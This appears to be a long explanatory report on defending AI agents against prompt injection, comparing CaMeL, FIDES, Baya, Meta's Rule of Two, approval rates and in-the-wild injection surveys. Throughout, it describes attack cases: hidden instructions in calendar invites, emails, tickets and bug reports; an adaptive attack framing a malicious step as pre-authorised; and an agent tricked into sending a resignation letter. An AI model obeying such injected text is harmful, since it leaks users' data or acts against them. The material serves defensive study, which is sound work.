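Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to handle unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about sales but is not allowed to see the figures yet. Only Alex and Priya may read the first email, and only Alex and Marco may read the second, so once the agent has read both, only Alex may read what it writes. The software therefore will not let the agent send its reply to Marco without asking Alex.

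FIDES checks labels before each tool call. One rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it. Another lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. This second rule does not prevent prompt injection by itself, but it limits what a successful attack can leak.

The planner works one step at a time, and the software hides untrusted text from it in variables. If the planner opens a variable, everything it does afterwards counts as influenced by untrusted data, so it loses access to the most consequential tools. It can often avoid this by asking a separate reader a yes-or-no question.

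Suppose the user wants the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one contains a meeting request. The planner needs only one bit of information, whether there is a request. If there is, the reader extracts the details in a fixed format, and the planner passes them to the calendar without seeing them. Costa and colleagues' policy can allow this because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

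### Six design patterns

A simpler system than CaMeL is sometimes enough. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* collects six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if the attacker wrote the request |
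| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading anything | Change what goes into a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another reads without tools | Distort the text or values that the reader returns |
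| Code then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Distort text that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen, but not the wording of the reply |

Map-reduce suits jobs that involve many documents. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, one model can check each file and output only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could write a file that tricks the model into labelling it an invoice, so that it is sent to accounts, but they could achieve the same thing with a fake invoice.

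Restricting an agent's tools gives only limited protection. In one of the paper's case studies, an assistant that organises files commits in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving them. An attacker could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. To prevent this, the plan also has to specify which folders the commands can use.

### Moving the meeting with Dana

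Suppose a user tells an agent, "Move my meeting with Dana to the time she proposes in her email." A planner can write the whole program from that sentence:

1. Find the next meeting with Dana in the calendar.
2. Find the latest email from Dana's saved address.
3. Have the reader return the start time she proposes.
4. Move the meeting to that time.

Only the time is missing. If meetings start on the hour or half hour, an eight-hour day has 16 slots, and 14 days have 14 × 16 = 224. Choosing one of them conveys

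log₂ 224 ≈ 7.8 bits

of information, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one typed character. The email may contain a thousand words of instructions, but the interpreter accepts only one of the 224 times. Nothing in the email can add a recipient, delete another meeting or open a window. A practical program would also let the reader return "no time found", in which case the agent would ask the user. That makes 225 possible answers, which is still under 8 bits.

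An attacker who controlled the email could still move the meeting to an inconvenient time, though the program could limit this further by accepting only slots when the user is free. The attacker would need access to Dana's account or a way to get text into her message, because the program looks for her saved address. If it searched for the name "Dana" instead, any stranger could send an email under that name.

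The limit also affects legitimate emails. Dana might write, "Thursday at 3, and could Priya join us?" The agent would move the meeting but leave Priya out, so the user would have to invite her separately. A planner could anticipate such requests by having the reader return names as well as a time, but then an attacker could add people to the meeting.

Free text would be even riskier. If the program copied Dana's explanation into the event's description, it would also copy any injected instruction, and another assistant might read it the next day.

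### What the guarantee leaves out

The program guarantees that the agent will only move this meeting, and only to one of the listed times, but it does not guarantee that Dana proposed the time the reader returned. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between hijacking, in which an attacker adds or changes the agent's steps, and outcome manipulation, in which the agent follows its plan but gets a bad result. The paper's system, Baya, prevents hijacking but does not try to prevent outcome manipulation.

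A summary is particularly easy to manipulate because the model reading the input has to return free text. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. An instruction in one email could make the summary empty, but the agent would still send it to the right person. CaMeL is also not designed to stop attacks that only change text, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

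Even a short answer can be dangerous if it determines what an action does. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a version of CaMeL that operates a computer by clicking on the screen. Text in a forum misled the model reading the screen about the position of an upvote button. The program still ran as written, but it clicked the wrong place and the site recorded a downvote. A pair of screen coordinates contains little more information than a meeting time, but a click can do almost anything the page allows.

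Private information can also leak without the agent copying it anywhere. Suppose a program opens one website if the user is free on Friday and another if not. Someone who runs both sites can tell whether the user is free by seeing which one the program opens. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, and Costa and colleagues argue that a rule strict enough to prevent them would block too much ordinary work. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system.

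*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, adds that several permitted data transfers may together amount to one that the policy was meant to prevent. CaMeLoT partly addresses this by checking the whole program, before it runs, against rules about the order of steps. The planner has to repair any program that breaks a rule.

All these systems also assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's message into the request, the planner will read the message as part of its instructions.

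### "Do what this ticket asks"

A planner cannot write a program for "do what this ticket asks" because the only description of the task is in the ticket, which the planner is not allowed to read. The customer may want a refund, a new password or a corrected address. Chow and colleagues give a similar example, finding an email from the user's boss and doing whatever it says, and they accept that their design cannot support such requests.

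Estimates of how common these requests are vary by benchmark. Chow and colleagues cite an analysis of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. None of the tasks required the agent to take new steps based on what it read. A fixed program could do 81% of them without a model reading anything. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, but the steps could still be fixed in advance.

AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted injections, contains more tasks whose steps depend on what the agent finds. Costa and colleagues put 5% of its workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks in this group, or about 20 of the 97 tasks overall. Some need only a yes-or-no answer, but many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. Researchers chose the tasks in both benchmarks, so neither measures how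 often real users make such requests, though nearly every message to a support desk is one.

One solution is to write a program for each common request in advance, such as resending a receipt, changing an address or passing the ticket to a person. The model that reads the ticket then chooses one of these programs. The customer can influence which program runs but cannot add a new one. A choice among eight programs carries only three bits of information, but it can still do harm if one of them issues refunds, so each program needs its own checks, such as whether this customer paid for the order.

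Another solution is to involve the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider an email containing a list of ten tasks. An agent that has read untrusted text would normally need approval for each task. They let the user endorse the email instead, and the agent then treats it as trusted and does all ten.

This saves nine interruptions, but the user has to vouch for every word the agent will read, including any hidden text. Vouching for a long ticket from a stranger may be harder than approving individual actions. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks that require acting on untrusted text "the deepest open problem here", because no one has a principled account of which ones an agent can do securely.

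### Tasks, time and money

CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to Narisetty and colleagues. None of the attacks it was designed to prevent succeeded. CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues found a larger loss. They used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and measured the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

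| AgentDojo environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Adding the checks to an ordinary agent ruined its performance on most tasks, because reading a single untrusted message blocked many later actions. FIDES recovered part of the loss by hiding untrusted text until the planner needed it. But FIDES did worse on the travel tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks, mainly because GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

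In the tests with attacks, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successes against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES, though AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three against FIDES. The researchers did not count an attack as successful if the policy had blocked or allowed the action, or if the attack had only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though some may still have had an effect.

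Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that such comparisons unfairly favor the ordinary agent, because a company would rarely let an undefended agent make payments or send email freely and would usually require a person to approve each consequential action. They therefore also counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any approvals. Using the model o3-mini, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES, completed 59.1% because its planner knew the labels and rules and could avoid steps that would need approval. Requiring fewer approvals also reduces the fatigue that Supabase warned about.

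A fixed plan does not always reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Chow and colleagues' Baya, which writes its program before it opens a website, solved 77.8% of 581 web tasks. An agent that used a browser and the sites' programming interfaces solved 66.7%, and one that used only a browser solved 55.1%. On a separate security benchmark, attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Baya, 16.2% against the agent that used both, and 25.5% against the browser-only agent.

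However, Baya took an average of 327 seconds per task, while the other two took 87 and 60. The researchers also had to prepare a documented list of operations for each website by hand. This list probably explains part of Baya's advantage, because it describes what each site can do and which rules it enforces. When a program fails, Baya gives the planner only restricted information about the error, because a full error message could contain an attacker's text.

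Planning is especially expensive when the agent has to operate a whole computer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a cost of $5.40 for a CaMeL-style agent on 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. The planner accounted for most of this cost because it had to write long programs that covered everything the agent might find on screen. In one version, extra checks on what the reader saw raised the total to $11.57.

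### Who writes the policies

People also have to write the policies. To add a new set of tools to Microsoft's labelling software, a developer has to specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that labels those results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. A company can do this once for its calendar, but an assistant may connect to dozens of services, and the policies need updating as the tools change.

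*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why this is harder for agents than for phone apps. An app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can approve them at installation. An agent's task changes with every request, so the correct permissions have to be worked out from a sentence in ordinary language. The paper lists reliably translating such sentences into enforceable rules as an unsolved research problem.

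The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the system requires users to specify and maintain policies. This makes Willison "deeply nervous". He writes that after two decades of working on application security, he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's cloud permission system.

### Testing the rules with an adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break defences that had looked strong against fixed lists of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers have also tested defences outside the model mainly against fixed lists.

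In June 2026, researchers reported an adaptive test of one such defence, Progent, which checks every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes these rules and can update them after the agent has read outside text, so the researchers aimed their attack at that model. They presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the protected agent completed only 27% of its tasks under attack, down from 45%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

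This is weak evidence that the defence is robust. Narisetty and colleagues tried one hand-written attack on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the attack's milder wording may have made it less persuasive to the agent. They did not test CaMeL or FIDES, whose policies do not depend on a model rewriting them during the task. An attacker who could not change those policies would have to do harm using actions the policies already allow. Narisetty and colleagues propose testing that next.

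### Adoption in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents. The main example is an agent that sorts public bug reports. If a malicious report tricks the agent into reading a file of secrets, the software treats the agent's context as private and either blocks the agent from posting a public comment or asks a person to approve the comment.

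In the example's settings, the agent may still comment after reading a stranger's report if it has not read anything private. An attacker could influence what the agent writes in public but could not make it publish the secrets. Developers also have to label the tools themselves. If they forget one, the software treats its results as trusted and public. Microsoft has asked users whether this default should be stricter.

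GitHub's server for connecting agents to its projects can now label files and issues from public projects as untrusted and those from private projects as trusted. The labels are optional, and Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line coding agent, has experimental support for them. They can block leaks from private projects like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. Treating private projects as trusted is convenient, but it doesn't protect against a malicious colleague who can write to one.

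Google has adopted part of the idea in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that can veto any action the browser's agent proposes. This model receives information about the action but not the web page, so a page cannot give it instructions directly. Parker writes that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design.

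But Chrome's main planner still reads web pages before choosing what to do. This lets the agent respond to things on a page that nobody anticipated, which CaMeL's planner cannot do, but it does not have CaMeL's guarantee that a page cannot add a step. Parker describes Chrome's planner as "inherently vulnerable" to indirect injection, and the checking model can make mistakes, unlike a fixed rule. To limit the damage, ordinary code prevents the agent from opening web addresses that the model has made up, and the agent tries to get the user's permission before it buys something or sends a message.

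## What the cases share and how each feature could change

Systems such as CaMeL and FIDES take a lot of engineering. A product designer can also reduce the risk by changing the feature, for example by limiting who can write to it or what the agent can do after reading. Every such change takes something away from the user, and how much depends on the feature, because the five inputs differ in who writes them and what they are for.

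| Feature | Who can write to it | Cost of an attempt | Does the agent need the free text? | Does it properly contain requests? | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar invites | Anyone with the address, unless the user restricts invites | Almost nothing | Only for some questions | Sometimes | Leaked meetings, an opened window | Demonstrated on Gemini; criminals' invites have targeted people |
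| Emails | Anyone with the address | Almost nothing | Yes | Often | Stolen company data, fraudulent payments | Demonstrated on Copilot; criminals have sent hidden instructions, with no known success |
| Support tickets | Any customer, or anyone who finds the form | Almost nothing | Usually | Nearly always | Leaked records and access tokens, false refunds | Demonstrated |
| Bug reports and pull requests | Anyone with a GitHub account | Almost nothing | Yes, to investigate a bug | Nearly always, including commands to run | Stolen credentials, altered software | Seen in use against Cline |
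| Reviews, papers and applications | Customers, authors, applicants | Little for a review, months of work for a paper | Yes | Rarely | A wrong verdict | Seen in use, with no known case of a dishonest author benefiting |

The harm depends more on the agent's permissions than on how much an outsider can write. An event title is one of the shortest texts in the table, but one was enough to make Gemini open a window, because Gemini had permission to control it. An attacker who writes a research paper has dozens of pages to work with but can change only the review's verdict.

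An attacker who wants data also needs a way to receive it. When the attack arrives in a ticket or bug report, the sender can read the agent's reply there. Willison's *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes another demonstration, in which an agent acted on an outsider's support ticket with an employee's privileges and returned the data through the ticket. With invites and emails, researchers had to find another route, such as a web address or a shared event.

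The best-documented criminal attack used a bug report. Open-source projects publish their workflow files, so an attacker can study the agent's setup and practise on a copy, which is much harder with a company's email assistant. But investigators can also study public projects more easily, so similar attacks on private inboxes may have gone unnoticed.

The most important difference for a designer is whether the input is supposed to contain requests. A program that summarises reviews could ignore every instruction in them and lose almost nothing. A support agent would be useless if it ignored every request, so its designer has to limit which ones it can carry out.

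### Fewer writers and fewer words

Restricting who can post suits shop reviews, where the other changes help little. The program that summarises the reviews may have no tools to remove, and it can't skip the text because shoppers want to know what people wrote. If a shop accepts reviews only from people who bought the product from it, each attempted attack costs the price of the product and leaves a payment record. A determined competitor can still afford a few purchases, and the shop loses honest reviews from people who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere.

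Known-sender settings apply the same idea to calendars. They are little trouble for someone who mostly meets colleagues, but a recruiter or salesperson would have to handle many genuine invites by hand.

Fixed fields suit support tickets because many customers want one of a few things. A form can ask for an order number and offer a menu of choices such as a refund, a replacement or a change of address. Ordinary code can check both answers, and the agent never reads a sentence from the customer. But a customer with an unusual problem has nowhere to explain it unless the menu includes "something else" and those messages go to a person.

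*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a looser version for a furniture shop's chatbot. Customers type whatever they like, and the software compares each message with a list of approved requests. It acts only if it finds a close enough match. An attacker might manipulate the comparison, but the designers can make sure every request on the list is safe to run. The chatbot will refuse reasonable requests that nobody thought to list.

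A shorter text box is a weaker substitute for fixed fields. Nassi and colleagues fitted their calendar attacks on Gemini into event titles.

Showing the agent less than the person sees works well for calendars. To answer "Am I free on Saturday?", an assistant needs only the start and end times of Saturday's events. If the software had supplied only those times, Gemini could have answered without reading the event description that contained Miggo's instruction. The user could still open the calendar and see the full details.

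Other questions, such as "What is my next meeting about?", do need the text. The software could hide the text of a stranger's invitation until the user accepts it, and report only that someone outside the user's contacts has sent an invitation for three o'clock. The assistant then couldn't tell the user that the invitation was from a new client, or that the meeting was across town. Once the user accepted, the assistant would read the text and the risk would return.

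### A mail connector without a send button

An email assistant usually needs to read the text of messages, and people often want help most with messages from strangers. Limiting what the assistant can do while it reads is therefore better than withholding the text. According to Willison (2025), the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove.

Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a design of this kind. Considus makes a connector that lets an AI assistant use an account with the email provider Proton. The description is the maker's own rather than an independent test, but it openly identifies which defences are weak.

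The connector has three settings. "Readonly" gives the assistant no tool that can change mail or files. "Organise" lets it file, label and draft messages but leaves out the five tools that send mail. "Full" includes every tool. Considus prefers to leave a tool out rather than rely on the assistant to refuse to use it, because an attacker can try to talk the assistant out of refusing. Under "organise", an email with instructions to forward invoices can at most produce a draft.

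The user has to check and send every draft, but even a careful user might send private data to an attacker without seeing it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that an injected instruction could make an assistant encode the data in a reply using characters that do not appear on screen.

For people who choose "full", the connector records where it saw each address and blocks email to any address that has appeared only in the body of a message or in an attachment. This rule doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so an attacker can't bypass it by persuading the model. The drawback is that when a colleague writes "please send this to our new accountant" and gives an address, the user has to add that address to a settings file or send the email personally.

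The rule has a large gap, however, because the assistant could still send private data in a reply to an attacker's email. As Considus describes it, the assistant may write to any address it has seen in a From, To, Cc or Reply-To line, which includes the address the attacker wrote from. The rule does stop an attacker from redirecting mail to an address mentioned only in the text of an email.

Two other defences depend on the assistant's cooperation. The connector labels text from attachments as untrusted, which Considus compares to a "no junk mail" sticker. The connector also blocks each outgoing message until the assistant marks it as confirmed, which the assistant should do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and body. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because an assistant that an attacker has manipulated could mark the message as confirmed without showing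 it to the user. In a stronger design, the mail program would ask the user directly, and the model would have no way to answer.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a general rule for deciding what to remove. An agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
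- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start again with an empty context, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must provide another reliable check. Unlike the lethal trifecta, the rule covers an agent that deletes meetings or opens windows.

When a feature's main input is untrusted (A), an unsupervised agent can have access to private data or sensitive systems (B) or the ability to change things or communicate externally (C), but not both. An email assistant almost always has B, since an inbox is private, so it should only summarise and draft. A support agent that replies to customers has C, so its designer has to remove B as far as possible, for instance by letting the agent see only what the verified customer may already see. A bug-sorting agent can post comments if it has no access to anything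 valuable.

Meta also suggests that an email agent could give up A by reading messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends. That would exclude much of the mail people want help with. For coding agents inside a company, Meta proposes filtering material by author and having people review anything the filter wrongly blocks. Such filtering suits a private codebase better than a public project that wants bug reports from newcomers.

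Meta partly based its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, quotes Chromium's 2019 rule that code should combine no more than two of these three: untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's programmers can often switch to a safer language without changing what the browser does. An agent's designer has no equivalent choice, because removing private data or the ability to act usually removes something the user wanted.

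Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, called Meta's rule the best practical advice available but objected to part of it. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", but Willison pointed out that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could change only things that don't matter to the user's security, such as files in an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

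Ayzenberg's answer makes the rule more consistent, but designers must then work out which systems matter. That can be difficult. Cline's bug-sorting job seemed to hold little of value, but it shared a cache with the job that published releases.

The rule also applies to one session at a time, but an attacker's text can outlast a session. Suppose an agent reads strangers' emails and saves notes for later. Another session, with access to private data and the power to act, might treat those notes as trusted. Each session would appear to follow the rule, but the attacker's instruction could pass from one to the other. The designer would have to treat the notes as untrusted too, as FIDES does with anything derived from untrusted data.

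The rule offers very little protection for reviews and papers. A program that summarises public reviews may have neither B nor C and still recommend the wrong product. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent "lower consequence outcomes", including misinformation in an agent's response. A false summary is the main problem for a shop or a conference, though it may be a minor one for an email assistant.

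Meta also accepts that the rule does not fit some popular uses, such as agents that run in the background, where asking for approval would be disruptive. Even when a person has to approve each action, they may do so without reading the request.

### How carefully people approve

A confirmation step fits bug reports and pull requests well, because maintainers already review changes before accepting them. An agent could investigate a bug on an isolated machine and propose one fix. The maintainer would no longer wake up to a finished repair, but would have one decision to make instead of dozens.

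For email, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers approval a fairly small burden on a desktop computer and a much larger one through a voice assistant. It also advises against exempting messages to colleagues, which would keep data inside the company but let an attacker make the assistant ask a coworker to approve something dangerous.

The most detailed published evidence on approvals comes from coding. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in the company's coding agent. An earlier figure from Anthropic, reported by Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these high rates do not prove that users are careless.

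Anthropic therefore commissioned a more direct test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If people caught injected actions at the overall rate of 13.6%, a confirmation step would lower a 1% attack success rate only to about 0.86%.

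The experiment may exaggerate the problem. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command, although knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful than usual. Coding agents also ask for permission unusually often. Users might more easily notice a request to open a window, just after they have asked about meetings, than one more command in a long series.

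Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used a mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. But when Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. This suggests that people pay more attention to an occasional question about the whole task than to constant questions about individual commands. The figure doesn't measure how well users spot danger, since some of them probably just wanted a different approach.

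Anthropic responded by replacing most of the prompts with a classifier that checks each action, which became the default for many users in August 2026. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. Anthropic published these results to justify the change, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to interpret. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the classifier on, and none succeeded. However, it had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model. Even with no permission checks or added safeguards, their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%, so there was little room to measure what the classifier added. In a separate test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company,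 the improved classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How common injections are

Most of the attacks in the table were demonstrations by researchers. The April 2026 study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* examined how often people plant injections on the web. It used about half of the October 2025 archive from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. A search of 1.2 billion addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections found 27,860 matches. The researchers then grouped similar matches and reviewed them by hand, because many pages only quote such phrases in tutorials or news articles.

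This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected computers, raised the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

Website operators put about 81% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other contributions from visitors, the kind of text most like a bug report or a customer review. Other outside contributors, such as people posting job adverts or marketplace listings, accounted for 18%.

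Few of the injections resembled the attacks on Gemini or Copilot. In the full collection, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce useless output, such as strings of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, about 3,100 to expose bots, 502 to get positive reviews, and 48 to promote job candidates. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system prompt. Some injections had more than one purpose.

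About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors. To test whether they worked, the researchers had 13 models summarise 100 of the pages in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (about 1.6%), including six in which the model had identified it as an injection. Small models reading plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden, so a designer who simplifies pages for a model should remove the hidden passages first.

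The researchers describe their count as a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unfamiliar wording, other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also doesn't cover inboxes, calendars or private ticket systems, where an attacker targeting a particular victim would send the text. The study is therefore better evidence about agents that browse the web than about most of the features in the table. GitHub is an exception because much of its text is public. Nakibly and Babo also found very few hidden attacks when they searched it.

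Google's researchers scanned Common Crawl too, and concluded that attackers had not yet "productionized this research at scale", as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. But they also found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Both studies came out before Barracuda and Sublime reported hidden instructions in phishing emails in October 2026.

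## Whether the overlap is inherent

People who say that prompt injection can never be fixed may mean any of three things: that language models cannot perfectly separate instructions from data, that some tasks require an agent to follow instructions written by strangers, or that false information can mislead even an agent that never obeys strangers. Each claim needs its own evidence, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

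### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison compared prompt injection to SQL injection when he named it in 2022. In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison is dangerous because developers who rely on it may expect a complete fix that does not exist.

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up orders by surname. A careless programmer might paste whatever the customer types into the middle of a database command:

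SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '[typed text]'

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But a customer can type a quotation mark too, which ends the name early, and the database will then treat the rest of the typed text as part of the command. It might return everyone's orders. A parameterised query prevents this by leaving a gap in the command and sending the name separately:

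SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?

The database determines what the command does without using the name. It then compares all of the typed text, including any quotation marks, with the surnames on file and finds no match. Rewording the text doesn't help an attacker, because the database never interprets the name as a command.

A language model has no such gap for data to fill. It uses both the developer's instructions and the stranger's email to predict the next token. David C describes labels and training as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that does not make one. He calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever stop prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries stop SQL injection. He advises limiting what a confused model can do, and says that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may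 not be a good use case for ...".

OpenAI takes a similar view of its own browser agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people. The company had trained a model to attack the agent, and this model could try each attack in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning before revising the attack. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email in the inbox made the agent send the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

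OpenAI retrained the agent against such attacks and expects to keep lowering the risk, but it says the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". It does not call them impossible, and neither OpenAI nor the NCSC offers a proof that they are. Still, OpenAI sells the agent, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

### The inseparability theorem

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) set out to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in models of the current design. Their argument starts with a guessing problem in which a fair coin toss decides whether a model is given trusted or untrusted text. A guesser sees only z, the model's internal representation of the text, and has to say which kind of text it came from.

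Let p(z) be the probability that trusted text produces z, and q(z) the probability that untrusted text does. The best strategy is to name whichever source is more likely, so the guesser is wrong only when the less likely source produced z. Adding this up over every possible z gives

lowest possible error = ½ Σ min(p(z), q(z)) = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences |p(z) − q(z)|. It is 0 when the two kinds of text produce the same representations equally often, and 1 when they never produce the same one. At TV = 0 the guesser is wrong 50% of the time. At TV = 0.98 the error is ½ × (1 − 0.98), or 1%. The error is zero only if TV is 1.

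A model's attention mechanism combines information from different parts of the context, so untrusted text affects the calculation that leads to a tool call. An attacker can reword or encode a message in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of examples. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside the model's shared processing can guarantee perfect protection.

The formula is standard statistics, but its implications for a real model depend on TV, which they did not measure. Single words out of context are certain to overlap, because most models give "forward" the same starting representation in an email as in the user's request. Pant and colleagues found that 62% to 82% of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages, depending on how the model divides text into tokens.

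An agent, however, chooses a tool call based on words in context. In later layers, the representation of "forward" also reflects the surrounding text, including the markers that show whose message it is in. Pant and colleagues assume that these later representations overlap too. They describe this assumption as unnecessary for the main result, but the proof depends on it.

Pant and colleagues' evidence for the assumption comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They compared 300 samples from system prompts with 300 from users' messages, using a different measure of distance. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at the last. They interpret this as overlap at every layer, but two groups with no representation in common can also produce such values. The samples were also separate texts, not trusted and untrusted passages in the same context.

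Another difficulty is that the theorem could be correct and still reveal little about which model is safer. The property it concerns requires a model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or save a memory to depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is worded or encoded. A model that obeyed every instruction in every email, however worded, would meet this requirement, while a model that almost never obeyed would violate it if rewording an email raised the chance of a forwarded schedule from one in a billion to two in a billion.

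The last step of the proof also doesn't follow. The proof shows that good behaviour on the training examples cannot guarantee good behaviour on a new wording. This means that the model could fail on a new wording, but the proof concludes that it will.

The theorem also doesn't give a rate of successful attacks. When Pant and colleagues tried five known techniques on two small models, both models refused every time. The attacks changed the length and tone of some answers, which the researchers acknowledge is not strictly a violation. A determined attacker could do better by choosing text whose representation resembles that of trusted text. Pant and colleagues expect the guesser's error to approach 50% as attackers try harder, but they do not prove it.

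They say the theorem does not apply to designs that enforce separation. These include models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts, models whose structure prevents untrusted text from influencing the parts that choose actions, and systems in which outside software decides which actions to allow, as CaMeL does. They name ASIDE, which rotates the representation of data, as an early example of the separation they want. But many attacks still succeeded against ASIDE, so a design that the theorem does not cover can still be unsafe.

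Adaptive attackers keep beating defences that depend on models separating instructions from data, which is the better evidence that current models cannot do this perfectly. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past such defences, and "conjecture" seems the right label. Even if the conjecture is true, it limits what a model can do alone, and a developer can still put fixed rules around the model.

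### Instructions that the user wants followed

A model that could perfectly identify every instruction in an email would still have to decide which ones to follow. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The page tells the agent to bake at 350°F, and also to email the user's data to someone. Both instructions come from the same stranger, but the agent should accept only the first, because the second doesn't serve the user's purpose.

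Siu and colleagues call their approach contextual security. An action is secure only if it meets four conditions:

- The agent is still pursuing a task that the user was allowed to set.
- The action serves that task.
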